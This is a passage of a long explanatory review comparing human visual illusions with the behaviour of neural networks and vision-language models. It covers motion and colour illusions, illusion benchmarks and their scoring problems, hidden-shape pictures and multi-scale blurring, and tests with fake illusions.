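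Removing parts of a network can at least show what that network needs. Dual has one pathway for moving patterns of brightness, another for more complex features, and a later stage that combines signals across the picture. When Rosario and colleagues retrained it without either pathway, its match with people fell substantially. The match also fell when they left out training videos of certain materials. They trained two rival models on all of Dual's videos, and neither came close to Dual's match with people, so the videos alone don't explain its result. Rosario and colleagues suggest that theories of the snakes based only on brightness signals may be incomplete. That goes a bit further than the evidence, since Bach and Atala-Gérard's detectors use only those signals, and a different system may not need every part that Dual needs.

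### Colours from a black-and-white top

Researchers can also change what a network learns from, which they can't do with an adult. That is the main appeal of *Predictive networks generate motion-induced color illusions* (Kyohei Ueda, Lana Sinapayen and Eiji Watanabe, *Scientific Reports*, 2026). The study is about Benham's top, a disc with black arcs on white that people see in faint colours when it spins.

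*Why Do We See Colors in a Black-and-White Top?* (National Institute for Basic Biology, 2026) describes a network trained to predict the next frame of natural videos. When the researchers showed it a spinning black-and-white top, faint colours appeared in the predicted images although the input contained none. The colours changed with the colours of the moving objects in the training videos. The researchers tested this with natural footage, computer graphics and simple clips of moving red, green and blue squares. They propose that the network learns an association between motion and colour, which black-and-white motion then triggers.

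In the Bayesian account, this is a prior that is known to come from training. Because changing the training changes the illusion, the objection that one can always choose a prior to suit an illusion doesn't apply. The result doesn't show that people see the colours for the same reason. The institute says only that the effect may not be completed in the retina and may also involve prediction from past experience.

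Nautilus' *AI Can See Optical Illusions* (2026) reports that moving the arcs or reversing the spin altered the network's colours as it does for people, and treats the study as further confirmation that the colours come from feedback in the visual cortex. But changing the colours in the videos tests what the network learned, and provides little evidence about whether feedback is necessary. A closer test would be whether exposing people to differently coloured moving objects changes the colours they see in the top.

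### A shift in position that networks lack

Some human errors don't show up in networks at all. The literature that Kirubeswaran and Storrs review includes several, such as crowding, where nearby clutter makes an object hard to identify. A case from York University in Toronto is unusually informative because the researchers had recordings from a brain area as well as people's answers.

After someone watches a pattern drift to the right for a while, a stationary object seems displaced to the left. Yakubovskaya, Ramezanpour and colleagues (2026), in *The macaque IT cortex but not current artificial vision networks*, used this motion aftereffect because the test picture never changes. Only what came before it does. Twenty-two people watched drifting stripes for 30 seconds, with three-second top-ups later, then saw an object for a tenth of a second and clicked where its centre had been. Their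 clicks moved 0.20 degrees of visual angle to the left after rightward motion and 0.13 degrees to the right after leftward motion. (A little finger at arm's length covers about one degree.)

In macaques, the team recorded from inferior temporal (IT) cortex, a late stage of the visual system best known for recognising objects. They summarised the cells' responses to a picture as a list of numbers $r$ and fitted a formula that estimates the object's horizontal position:

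$$\hat{x}=w\cdot r+b.$$

They fitted the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ to responses without prior motion, then kept them fixed. If the same picture produces a response $r'$ instead of $r$ after the stripes, the estimate changes by $w\cdot(r'-r)$.

The position signal in IT moved 0.71 degrees to the left after rightward motion. After leftward motion it moved 0.14 degrees to the right, which was not statistically significant, so the evidence for a shift in both directions is weaker in the monkeys than in people. The monkeys only looked at the pictures and gave no judgement, so the recordings show only that the position signal changes in the direction of the human illusion.

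An ordinary image network gives the same $r$ for the same picture whatever came before, so it can't have this illusion. The researchers therefore added a kind of fatigue to five networks by making their units respond less and less, at rates taken from the recorded cells. If every unit lost the same share of its response, so that $r'=cr$, the estimate would be $c\,w\cdot r+b$ whether the stripes had moved left or right. With realistic rates, which varied between units, the shift was still practically zero. The team also tested two video networks, which carry information over from earlier frames.

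| System | Estimate after leftward motion minus estimate after rightward motion |
|---|---|
| People | 0.33° |
| Macaque IT cortex | 0.84° |
| Five image networks with added fatigue | −0.0002° to 0.0018° |
| SlowFast, a video network | 0.019° |
| ConvRNN, a video network with feedback | −0.0016° |

The illusion did appear when the researchers imposed the change they had measured in the monkeys. They calculated a transformation that turns IT responses before the stripes into responses after them, and when they applied it to three image networks, position estimates shifted as they do in people. This shows that the networks' internal features can express the illusion, but the result was close to guaranteed because the transformation came from data that already contained the shift. The experiment doesn't show what process would produce such a change in a network, or what produces it in the brain.

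It is too early to say that video networks in general lack the effect, because two rounds of the same project reached opposite conclusions about one architecture, SlowFast. An earlier conference abstract, *Motion adaptation induced object position bias in macaque IT* (Yakubovskaya, Ramezanpour and colleagues, 2024), reported that SlowFast showed a bias similar to the one in IT. In the 2026 paper, SlowFast's shift is in the human direction but about one seventeenth of the human size.

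Neuroscience News' *Optical Illusion Exposes Blind Spot in AI Vision* (2026) presents the networks' lack of the illusion as a weakness. But the object in the experiment's pictures hadn't moved, so the networks' output was correct. Lacking the illusion is a flaw in a model of the brain, but not obviously in a system built to locate objects. It could be a flaw there too if the process behind the aftereffect also helps vision cope with moving scenes, as the York team suspects.

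A follow-up, *Primate vision reveals a missing principle for robust dynamic AI* (Kar, 2026), tested that wider ability by comparing many image and video networks with people and macaque IT when an object's appearance was disrupted but its motion stayed intact. Most video recognition networks did poorly. Networks trained to predict how a scene will develop did much better and came closest to IT, which gives some new support to the idea behind PredNet. But no network reproduced the shift in IT responses over time from depending mostly on appearance to signalling motion whatever the object looks like.

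## Question-and-answer benchmarks that compare models with people

Vision-language models answer in words, so researchers can ask a model and a person the same question about an illusion. Since 2023, several teams have built benchmarks on this idea, each a fixed set of pictures and questions with an answer key used to score models. The answer key is hard to set for illusions because the same picture has two defensible answers.

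### Two answers to one question

Suppose a Müller-Lyer figure has two equally long lines, one above the other, and the top line has arrow tails at its ends. The physically right answer is that the lines are equal. The humanlike answer, which matches what most people see, is that the top line is longer. In *Grounding Visual Illusions in Language*, Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2023) tested whether models share human illusions, so their benchmark, GVIL, gives credit for the humanlike answer. *IllusionVQA* (2024) gives credit for the physically right answer. A model that always reported the illusion would do very well on GVIL and fail IllusionVQA.

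Answers about an illusion can reasonably be scored by what is physically in the image or by what people perceive. Someone who mentions "the darker square" in the checker-shadow picture means square A, and a model that only compared pixels wouldn't know which square that was. But in medical imaging, a humanlike misjudgement could do harm, as Mao, Tang and Suhr (2024) point out in *Evaluating Model Perception of Color Illusions in Photorealistic Scenes*. Their questions specify the standard with an opening phrase such as "based on pixel values" or "according to human perception". The other two early benchmarks, *HallusionBench* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2023) and *IllusionBench+* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), mostly reward the physical answer.

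| Benchmark | Pictures | Source of human answers | Answer that earns credit | A main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GVIL, by Zhang and colleagues | 100, made from 16 illusions | the research team | humanlike | at best 44.5% humanlike, on one of four tasks |
| HallusionBench, by Guan and colleagues | 346, only some of them illusions | none | physical | GPT-4V: 31% of questions right on every version of the picture |
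| *IllusionVQA* | 374 | human volunteers: 91% | physical | GPT-4V: 63% |
| *IllusionBench+* | 1,051 | two people, 200 pictures: 92% | mostly physical | GPT-4o: 81% on true-or-false questions |
| Mao and colleagues | 19,000, half of them illusions | 241 people, five per picture | depends on the wording | LLaVA-1.5: 35% physically right on contrast illusions |

The models in the table date from 2024 or earlier. GPT-4V was the first version of OpenAI's GPT-4 to accept images, GPT-4o was its successor, and LLaVA-1.5 is a small open model. The scores are therefore out of date, but the benchmark designs are still worth studying because newer benchmarks have most of the same problems.

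In *IllusionVQA*, people did well overall but answered only 63% of questions about size and 61% of questions about colour correctly. GPT-4V did better on both when its prompt included four worked examples. People lost marks on these questions because they saw the illusion, as people with normal vision do. A model that beats them may measure the picture more accurately, or it may just know the answer. The overall comparison is also biased, because *IllusionVQA* excluded pictures that GPT-4V could already describe. This lowers GPT-4V's score compared with an unselected set, and may lower the scores of similar models too.

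### The page and the scene

Pictures that show depth are ambiguous in another way. In one GVIL picture, two people are equally tall on the page, but perspective makes the one on the right look taller. If that person is standing twice as far away, they are twice as tall in the scene, so the answer "the one on the right" is correct about the scene, though false about the page. Scoring that answer as humanlike doesn't show whether a model has the illusion or has read the scene correctly.

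This may be one reason why the GVIL models matched people best on perspective illusions, but it isn't the whole explanation, because colour constancy has the same ambiguity and the models matched people least there. A red ship behind a blue filter still looks red to people, and the ship in the scene is red, whatever colour the pixels are.

Questions can specify whether to answer by pixel values or by human perception, which should fix this if the model follows the instruction. When Mao and colleagues asked LLaVA-1.5 about contrast illusions "based on pixel values", it gave the physical answer 35.4% of the time and the humanlike one 41.2%. When they asked about human perception instead, the figures were 32.4% and 37.4%, so the change in wording had little effect on its answers.

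### What the first benchmark measured

GVIL has four tasks. In the first, a model might see two identical balls, initially without the inducers that create the illusion and then with them, and say each time whether the balls are the same colour. "Same" followed by "different" counts as humanlike, and "same" both times counts as "no illusion". If the model calls the balls different without inducers, the team discards the pair. Across 12 versions of four models, 15.6% of the results were humanlike and 35.4% were "no illusion". About half were unusable, mostly because the models couldn't recognise two identical objects as identical. The "no illusion" results include those of any model that answers "same" to everything.

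In the other tasks, the model picks an object that fits a description, chooses a description for an object, or draws a box around something like "the smaller orange ball". Each picture has a flipped version that reverses the humanlike answer, and the model must match people on both. The highest humanlike rates were 14.0% for picking an object and 11.2% for choosing a description. Both tasks offer two options, so random guessing would score 25%. Scores well below that suggest that the models tended to give the same answer to both pictures, and that the results reflect this tendency more than the effect of the illusions.

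The box task is better evidence. Unified-IO XL, the largest version of an early open model, reached 44.5%. Zhang and colleagues also measured the attention weights of another model, OFA, on this task. These weights indicate how much each part of the picture contributes to the model's processing. Without inducers, the weights for "smaller" were spread almost evenly over two equal balls. With inducers, they shifted toward the ball that people call smaller, though less than they did when one ball was actually smaller. So the inducers influenced the model. But all the human answers came from the researchers, who chose the pictures and knew what the illusions should look like.

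### What famous pictures can't show

A model may answer a question about a famous illusion correctly by recalling the answer, though Sun and colleagues note that such answers give the impression that models "see through" illusions. The more famous a benchmark's pictures are, the more this matters. When Mao and colleagues asked GPT-4o to explain each example in *IllusionVQA*, 59.3% of the explanations contained a phrase such as "well-known" or "famous". This doesn't prove that GPT-4o answered the benchmark's questions from memory, but a high score on those pictures would be weak evidence of seeing.

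Guan and colleagues therefore included edited pictures in HallusionBench. The benchmark has 1,129 yes-or-no questions about charts, maps, videos and other material. Of these, 144 concern illusions, half in the original and half in an edited version. GPT-4V recognised the illusions and could name them, but it often failed on the edited versions. LLaVA-1.5 did badly on both versions. Over the whole benchmark, GPT-4V got 79.6% of the easy questions right and 38.4% of the hard ones, which use edited images.

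The researchers then classified the errors. If a model was right about the original picture and repeated its answer for the edited one, they called the error "language hallucination" and attributed it to stored knowledge. This explanation is plausible for the Chubb illusion, in which the surroundings alter the apparent contrast of a patch, because GPT-4V named the figure. In general, though, the evidence is too weak to support the label. A model that can't resolve the edit would also repeat its answer, and HallusionBench has no pictures without inducers to rule this out.

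*IllusionBench+* has 19 "trap" images, which are fake illusions made by editing famous ones. GPT-4o got 77% of true-or-false questions right on the 164 classic illusions and 50% on the traps. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that models report illusions when a pattern is merely familiar. That is plausible, but the trap score is weak evidence because it rests on fewer than 40 answers, about two per picture. Four weaker models with a strong tendency to answer "true" all got 52.6%, slightly better than GPT-4o. The answer key also labels every trap as containing an illusion, so a model that identified the real difference and answered that there was no illusion would be marked wrong. People got 100%, but they saw a proportional sample of 200 pictures, which would include only about four traps.

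### How an average hides opposite errors

Most benchmarks report one accuracy figure over all their pictures. If a set has $n_g$ questions on genuine illusions and $n_f$ on altered ones, and a model's accuracy on them is $a_g$ and $a_f$, the overall score is

$$A=\frac{n_g a_g+n_f a_f}{n_g+n_f}.$$

With equal numbers of genuine and altered figures, a model that answers "equal" for every picture gets $a_g=1$ and $a_f=0$, so $A=0.5$. A model that always follows the inducers gets $a_g=0$ and $a_f=1$, and the same overall score. Two real models come close to these extremes on the Ebbinghaus pictures of Sun and colleagues. GPT-5 failed on the altered figures and Claude Haiku 4.5 on the genuine ones, so their averages would be 0.50 and 0.48 despite nearly opposite behaviour.

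When a benchmark has more genuine figures than altered ones, the average score favours models that recall the familiar answers. A model that got every classic illusion in *IllusionBench+* right and every altered "trap" figure wrong would still score 90% on the two groups combined, assuming one question per picture.

HallusionBench also reports a stricter measure, which gives credit for a question only if the model answers it correctly for every version of the picture. GPT-4V got 31.4% and Claude 3 got 21.8%, while the other 13 models all scored below the 15.6% that random answers earned. Paired measures like this expose a model that always gives the same answer, but only the separate scores for each version show what kind of error it makes. GPT-5 and Haiku 4.5, for example, would both get zero on the Ebbinghaus figure even though they make different errors.

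### New pictures in realistic scenes

Mao and colleagues avoided famous figures by generating new ones. For contrast illusions, a program drew two squares on a background that was darker on one side, and an image generator turned the drawing into something like a photograph, for example of a baseball player between two stretches of wall. They made stripe illusions the same way. For filter illusions, they applied a colour filter to photographs so that an object people still see as red, for example, contained no red pixels. Five people judged each picture. It counted as an illusion if it fooled a majority, and as a control if all five answers matched the pixel values. These judgements are much better evidence of what people see than GVIL has.

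GPT-4o and Google's Gemini did only slightly better than the 33% expected from guessing on the control pictures for the contrast and stripe questions. The team therefore worked mainly with open models and first trained them to compare colours, using pictures without illusions. These models then got more than 75% of the controls right but did much worse on the illusions. Some errors were humanlike, while others matched neither the pixels nor human perception.

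The training may have contributed to the humanlike errors. In every control picture, what people see matches the pixel values, so a model could learn either to compare those values or to compare each square with its surroundings, and often be right. The two methods give different answers on the illusions. The same doubt applies to the image-only networks that the team trained on simple pictures without illusions. Those networks exceeded 95% accuracy on similar pictures but were less accurate on illusions.

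Still, the errors varied in a way that a memorised answer wouldn't explain. Adding stripes or using a background closer in colour to the squares made the illusion stronger for both people and LLaVA-1.5. Filters also fooled both more often on complex scenes than on single objects, perhaps because a scene contains more clues to the original colour.

Further training can teach a model to give both kinds of answer, at least for pictures from the same generator as the training images. LLaVA-1.5 had earlier confused the two, but after training on illusions with both wordings, it gave the physical answer to 83.9% of the pixel questions about contrast illusions and the humanlike answer to 79.0% of the perception questions.

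### Scores in 2026

The most recent results come from two benchmarks. Hou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Believing?*, wrote 1,004 multiple-choice questions on illusions and on anomalies such as a hand with six fingers. People averaged 93.3%, and the best of more than 20 models, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, got 69.2%. Zhao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LVLMs Uncover the Truth Behind Visual Illusions?*, collected 650 real photographs, including one of a van with a grey convertible painted on its side. On more than 3,000 questions, Gemini 3.1 Pro got 61.4%, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 got 59.2% and the open model Qwen3.5 got 57.3%. The second paper reports no human accuracy. Neither benchmark includes the Claude 5.5 models that Watanabe tested in October 2026.

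Both benchmarks count the physically true answer as correct, and both suggest that illusions are still hard for models. But the 24-point gap between people and Gemini 3 Pro combines results from tests of very different abilities. On geometric illusions, OpenAI's smaller o4-mini scored 97.2%, almost the same as people. On anomalies, Gemini 3 Pro scored about 44% and people scored 87%.

Hou and colleagues also gave GPT-4 Turbo the benchmark's questions and answer options without the images. It scored 88% on motion illusions and 61% on geometric ones, where guessing would score about 33% and 30%. A model can apparently do well on motion illusions by knowing that a still image doesn't move. People scored 100% on them, presumably because they also know this, even when the image appears to move. On anomalies, the model scored under 3% without the images, far worse than guessing, because the expected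 answer, such as five fingers on a hand, is wrong.

Zhao and colleagues found their photographs by searching the web for "optical illusions in the real world", so many probably appear online next to an explanation. Models may therefore know them better than expected, although photographs should be less familiar than textbook figures. Zhao and colleagues also asked models simply to describe the pictures, which can reveal noncommittal answers that a forced choice hides. Roughly 30% to 60% of the descriptions did not clearly state either the illusion or the truth, and most of these left out the part of the picture that causes the illusion.

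Extra reasoning has had mixed effects on performance. Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy at judging whether an object or attribute was really there rose from 65.3% to 67.8% when it reasoned first, while Qwen3.5's fell from 68.0% to 64.7%. Hou and colleagues found almost no overall change in Gemini 2.5 Pro when they told it to think step by step. The same instruction raised a small Qwen model's score on motion illusions from 79% to 94%, but only because the model reasoned that a static image can't move.

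### Illusions in video

Some illusions appear only over time, so a still picture can't test them. In *Can Video LLMs See Through Illusions?*, Ohira, Hirasawa and Komachi (2026) built a benchmark called VILQA from videos of these illusions. They report that some models answered as people generally do, and that models were also less susceptible to illusions than people.

When a video model doesn't report an illusion, the result is hard to interpret. The model may give the physically correct answer only because it doesn't combine information across frames, which some illusions depend on. In *Time Blindness* (2025), people identified more than 98% of patterns that are visible only across successive frames, while 15 video models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, scored near zero. A video benchmark therefore needs control clips with real motion, just as a test with the Ebbinghaus figure needs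 controls with unequal circles.

### Are larger models more humanlike?

The best-known claim from this line of work is that larger models are closer to human perception and so more susceptible to illusions. Zhang and colleagues based it on OFA and Unified-IO, each in four sizes. They correlated size with the humanlike rate in eight combinations of model and task. Six correlations were significant at a lenient threshold of 0.1, and three at the usual 0.05. They suggest this is because larger models are better at picking up patterns in data produced by people, whose descriptions already reflect the illusions.

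Mao and colleagues found the same trend in their contrast illusions, even though the question asked for pixel values. This usefully replicates the result on new pictures with properly tested human answers. But they again tested OFA and Unified-IO, so the evidence still comes from two old model families.

Other results don't fit as well. In GVIL's same-or-different task, OFA's humanlike answers peaked at the second-smallest size, and LLaVA's fell from 13 to 6 when the model grew from 7 to 13 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). On the 2026 photographs, accuracy in the InternVL3.5 family rose with size, from 27% at 1 billion parameters to 47% at 241 billion. If the family's errors were mainly humanlike, its larger models were less susceptible to the illusions. In the Qwen3.5 family, the 4-billion-parameter model beat the 9-billion one. Zhao and colleagues conclude that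 size doesn't determine performance and that training data matter more, though the steady rise within InternVL3.5 shows that size has some effect.

Hou and colleagues also found no consistent benefit from model size, but their clearest example mostly reflects one category. InternVL3.5 with 8 billion parameters beat the 38-billion version by 15 points overall. On motion illusions, the smaller model scored 83% and the larger one 4%. Because the six categories count equally, that gap accounts for 13 of the 15 points. The gap may depend on whether the model applied the rule that still pictures don't move.

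A larger model may also learn more about how people describe what they see, which would make its answers more humanlike on unfamiliar pictures. But it may memorise more famous illusions and their explanations too, which would make its answers physically correct on familiar ones. GPT-4o showed both patterns in one of Mao and colleagues' comparisons. It recognised the illusion in a well-known web image of two grey squares and answered that they were the same, but it gave the answer a person would give when shown a newly generated picture with exactly the same grey.

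## Pictures with hidden shapes that people see and models miss

Models usually miss the shape in hidden-shape pictures, whereas most of the pictures discussed so far fool people. A typical picture shows an ordinary village or forest whose roofs, shadows and trees together form a large rabbit, face or word. People may notice only the scene at first, then find the shape when they squint or step back. An image generator or a program makes each picture from scratch, so what a model has learned about famous figures is of little use.

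### Coarse structure and fine detail

Researchers typically make such pictures with ControlNet, an add-on that forces an image generator to follow a given layout. For example, given a black-and-white drawing of a rabbit and the description "medieval village", the generator produces a picture of a village whose dark and bright areas roughly follow the drawing.

The rabbit and the village have different *spatial frequencies*. Spatial frequency is the number of times light and dark alternate across a picture. In a picture 1,000 pixels wide, a hidden letter might have strokes and gaps that are each 150 pixels wide. This pattern repeats every 300 pixels, or about 3 times across the picture. Roof tiles 10 pixels wide with equal gaps repeat every 20 pixels, or 50 times. The letter is a low-frequency pattern and the tiles are a high-frequency one.

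Blurring replaces each point with the average of its surroundings. If the average covers a width $w$, a smooth wave that repeats every $p$ pixels keeps this fraction of its contrast:

$$\frac{\sin(\pi w/p)}{\pi w/p}.$$

With $w=40$, the tiles lose all their contrast because every average covers exactly two light and two dark stripes. The letter keeps 97% of its contrast. Shrinking the picture has a similar effect because it merges many pixels into one, and stepping back shrinks the image on the retina.

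### How often models find the shape

In *Illusory VQA*, Rostamkhani, Ansari and colleagues (2024) hid handwritten digits, clothes, animals and short strings of characters in generated scenes. For the first three sets, a model chose among ten categories and "no illusion", so guessing would score about 9%. Three people per set judged a tenth of the pictures. The researchers also tested the models on blurred, grey copies of the pictures.

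| System | Animals, plain picture | Animals, hidden | Animals, hidden, after blurring | Digits, hidden | Digits, hidden, after blurring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 35% | 84% | 37% | 68% |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro Vision | 87% | 25% | 86% | 22% | 64% |
| BLIP-2 | 100% | 33% | 94% | 16% | 40% |
| CLIP | 100% | 43% | 85% | 15% | 21% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 100% | 14% | 51% | 9% | 9% |
| People | not tested | 93% | not tested | 97% | not tested |

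Blurring the pictures helped every system in the table with animals, and all but LLaVA with digits. LLaVA's digit scores match those of a model that gives the same answer to every picture. Rostamkhani and colleagues point out that BLIP-2, an early open model, beat people on animals after blurring, but the margin was less than one percentage point and the people were looking at the unblurred pictures.

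The other two sets are harder to interpret. People identified only 75% of the hidden clothes, and GPT-4o identified only 67% of the clothes in plain pictures, so many mistakes probably come from confusing shirts with coats. On strings of characters, GPT-4o's error rate was 7% for plain text, 169% for hidden text and 122% for hidden text after blurring. The rate can exceed 100% because every character a model invents counts as an error. People had an error rate of 13% on the hidden text.

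A model that describes the village instead of the rabbit may have misunderstood the question, so Hemmat, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, asked about the shape and the scene separately. Their benchmark, IllusionBench (unrelated to *IllusionBench+*), contains about 32,500 pictures in which everyday objects, company logos or emoji shapes emerge from 11 kinds of scene. The researchers first showed each model the bare black-and-white shapes and kept only those it could name.

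Most of the models then named the hidden shape in only 10% to 30% of the pictures, and nearly all did better at naming the scene. The models could recognize the shapes themselves, and the prompt told them to look for one, so the failure wasn't due to unfamiliar shapes or a vague question. The 60 people who checked samples of the pictures got 96% to 97% right, but they had seen worked examples first, and Hemmat and colleagues warn against comparing their scores directly with the models'.

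The researchers also tested whether solved examples would help five open models. They put up to eight in the prompt, some with the same shape or the same scene as the test picture. The effect on accuracy was mixed, and the models still tended to name the scene when asked about the shape.

### Blurring at several scales

A single amount of blur can't suit every picture, because blur that removes roof tiles from around a huge letter will also erase a small one. Tu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SMSP*, built a method around this problem. Its name stands for Strategy of Multi-Scale Perception, and it needs no retraining:

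1. A filter removes all waves above a chosen frequency.
2. The method shrinks the result and pastes it in the middle of a white canvas as large as the original.
3. It repeats this with three settings. For a picture 1,000 pixels wide, they keep waves of up to about 6, 12 and 25 cycles and shrink the picture to 100, 200 and 400 pixels.
4. The model receives all three versions together with the original.

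The team tested the method on hidden digits, letters and Chinese characters. Half of the design used realistic scenes as backgrounds, and the other half used visual noise such as fine stripes. The table shows the share of pictures in which each model read the characters correctly.

| Model | Noise, original only | Noise, with SMSP | Scenes, original only | Scenes, with SMSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
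| Qwen3-VL-8B | 16.7% | 87.3% | 3.8% | 77.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 20.0% | 88.6% | 4.4% | 82.4% |
| GLM-4.5V | 28.5% | 83.5% | 4.9% | 69.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25.8% | 73.8% | 5.2% | 56.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 9.3% | 62.9% | 3.3% | 50.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.2% | 58.6% | 3.5% | 41.9% |
| People | 99.5% | not tested | 99.0% | not tested |

All six models read at least 87% of the same characters on a plain white page. The larger Qwen model has roughly 30 times as many parameters as the smaller one but did hardly any better on the original pictures.

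The comparison with people is less direct than it looks in the table. Tu and colleagues noticed that the fine background distracted their ten participants too, until they squinted or moved away from the screen. So a person got several looks at each picture, while a model got one. SMSP gives the model something closer to the human procedure. When the team only told the models to imagine looking at the picture as people did, accuracy hardly changed.

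Three versions of the picture worked much better than one. With only the most heavily processed version and the original, Qwen3-VL-8B read 76% of large hidden characters but 47% of small ones. With only the mildest version, it read 15% of the large ones and 88% of the small ones. The fixed blur from Rostamkhani and colleagues sometimes made results worse, lowering the same model's score on small characters in noise from 49% to 17%.

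### Recognising things by their outline

Researchers had earlier found a preference for detail in networks that only classify images. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018), Robert Geirhos and his collaborators tested convolutional networks (CNNs), then the standard design for image recognition. They used pictures whose shape and texture disagree, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. People go by the cat's shape, while the networks tended to go by the skin. Geirhos explains in Quanta Magazine's *Where We See Shapes, AI Sees Textures* that the idea came from the networks' trouble with noisy images. A little noise quickly ruins a picture's local structure but leaves the overall shape more or less intact.

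These networks may rely on something other than texture, though. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) suppressed one kind of image information at a time. They concluded that the networks rely mainly on local shape, such as the form of an ear or a wheel, and that modern training reduces this reliance. Local shape still wouldn't help a model find a rabbit that spans a whole village, so reliance on either texture or local shape would fit the failures on hidden shapes.

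A recent experiment with outlines suggests that the gap between people and networks is still large. In *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently*, five leading networks classified pictures that combined the outline of one object with the texture of another. The networks chose the object that matched the outline in 35% of trials and the one that matched the texture in 27%. People identified the outline in 87% of trials. The tasks differed, since people knew whether to report the outline or the texture, but even counting both answers as correct, the networks reached only 62%.

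Mugihiko Kato, Biyu He and their colleagues at New York University published a much broader comparison in *iScience* in September 2026. According to Südostschweiz's *KI hat gravierende Schwächen beim Erkennen von Formen* (2026), they altered 240 pictures from 48 everyday categories and showed them to people and to more than 200 networks. Some pictures were black silhouettes. Others showed only a texture, such as fur. In a third kind, many small copies of an object filled the frame, which preserved the object's inner details but destroyed its overall outline.

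No network matched the human pattern of successes and failures across all the conditions, and the networks consistently did worse than people when only the silhouette was available. Rhein-Zeitung's *Mensch besser als KI* (2026) mentions a cat that a network labelled a "crossword puzzle". That label is a category in ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs used to train many classifiers, so the network was probably choosing from a fixed list, which a VLM doesn't have to do.

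Unlike a hidden-shape picture, a silhouette contains no detail that could distract a network. The *iScience* result therefore suggests that networks get less information from an outline than people do, even when nothing competes with it. The VLMs in the hidden-shape studies had less trouble with plain shapes, because they could read the plain characters and Hemmat and colleagues had removed the shapes that a model couldn't name.

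### Is it a preference for detail?

The effect of filtering helps explain why models miss hidden shapes. Blurring adds no information to a picture, so if a model finds the rabbit only after the blur, the rabbit was already in the pixels and the model could already recognize one. If the cause were poor resolution, which is a possible explanation for the Ebbinghaus results, blurring should make the model do worse because it removes more detail. The improvement suggests instead that fine detail interferes with detecting the coarse shape.

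Tu and colleagues call this "high-frequency attention bias" and looked for it inside CLIP's vision encoder. They took the 20% of the image with the highest attention scores and measured how much of it lay on the characters. The share was nearly 100% for plain characters and 59.6% for hidden ones, rising to 73.7% when they filtered out the fine detail. The difference between plain and hidden characters is weak evidence, because the plain ones were on a white page with nothing else to attend to. The rise after filtering is better evidence, because only the fine detail changed.

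The size of the hidden shape may also matter. When the team filtered the pictures without shrinking them, Qwen3-VL-8B read only 43% of the large characters, compared with 77% for the full method. Fine detail doesn't easily explain the remaining errors, since the filter had already removed it. A large character covers many of the encoder's patches, and a model may struggle to assemble a shape from so many pieces. Shrinking puts the same shape into fewer patches. But shrinking alone also removes fine detail, so the experiment can't fully separate the two causes.

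Training can change the preference. Before training, CLIP found 15% of the hidden digits and 43% of the hidden animals in the tests by Rostamkhani and colleagues. After training on a few thousand such pictures, it found 92% and 94% without any filter. Blurring the pictures then made no difference for digits and lowered the score for animals to 89%. The test pictures came from the same generator as the training pictures, so CLIP may have learned to handle this type of picture and little else. Even so, the result counts against the claim in *200 AI Models Share One Surprising Blind Spot* (Voss, 2026) that the weakness is structural and not a matter of data. The 200 networks could share the weakness because their training was similar.

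The preference also makes sense for ordinary pictures. When Tu and colleagues gave Qwen3-VL-8B only the filtered versions of normal photographs and diagrams, its score on one general test of visual questions fell from 47.5% to 5%. With the originals included, it was 46.5%. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) similarly recommends networks that combine local texture with the overall arrangement of parts. In terms of the Bayesian account, one could call the preference a learned prior about which scale of a picture matters. Unlike recall of a famous figure, it doesn't depend on recognising a particular image.

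Models showed little sign of progress up to the end of 2025. Qwen3-VL-8B found 34% of hidden animals, about the same share as the much larger GPT-4o found in 2024. In realistic scenes, GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each read at most about 5% of the hidden characters. SMSP also raised the detection of hidden harmful images from 4% to 71%, which matters for content moderation.

These models are older than GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and the Claude 5.5 models, so it is unclear whether the newest models still fail. The test conditions may also matter more now, because Tu and colleagues gave each model a fixed image, whereas a model that can run image-editing code could shrink or blur the image if it detects that something may be hidden there.

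## Tests with pictures that only resemble illusions

Memory is of little use with hidden-shape pictures, but it does harm with fake illusions, because a model that answers from what it learned about the famous figure will be wrong.

### Ten illusions and their look-alikes

In late 2024, Ullman, a psychologist at Harvard, picked ten well-known illusions and made a fake version of each. His fake Müller-Lyer figure had lines of very different lengths. In the original grid illusion, people see grey blobs that aren't there, so he drew a grid with real grey blobs. He replaced the duck-rabbit with an ordinary duck. He also drew a simpler control for every illusion except the elephant with an unclear number of legs.

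He showed the pictures to OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3, Google's Gemini Pro and five smaller open models, and asked a simple question about each, such as which circle was bigger. He himself judged whether each answer was humanlike. For a genuine illusion, he accepted either "the red circle is bigger" or a reply that it only seems bigger. For fakes and controls, he accepted only the true answer. He describes this scoring as lenient. Because he accepted both kinds of answer for genuine illusions, we can't tell from a high score on them whether a model followed the inducers or knew the figure.

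Ullman predicted how different kinds of systems would score. People should give the humanlike answer to all three kinds of picture, while a system that recalls famous figures should fail only the fakes. A system that measures the picture should fail only the genuine illusions, because it would not report that one line looks longer. A model that always gives the same answer should get about half right on average.

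GPT-4o, Claude 3 and Gemini Pro recognised genuine illusions best, but they also labelled most of the pictures that only resembled illusions as illusions. The open models made fewer of these mistakes, but Ullman doesn't attribute this to better vision, because their scores were closer to those of a model that gives the same answer for every picture.

When he put "In the following visual illusion" before the question, the three leading models called all or nearly all of the fakes illusions, and they did much worse on the controls too. The open models' results changed little. This second result is weaker evidence against the models than it seems, because the phrase was false for every fake and every control. A person told that a drawing of a duck is a visual illusion might also look for a rabbit.

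The mistakes on controls are harder to explain away, because the leading models called some controls illusions even without the phrase. Ullman had drawn the controls only to check that models could do the basic task, but he concluded that some were themselves fake illusions. His questions may have contributed to these mistakes. "Are the horizontal lines crooked or straight?" is the standard question about the café wall illusion, and people rarely ask it about anything else, so the wording alone could prompt the textbook answer.

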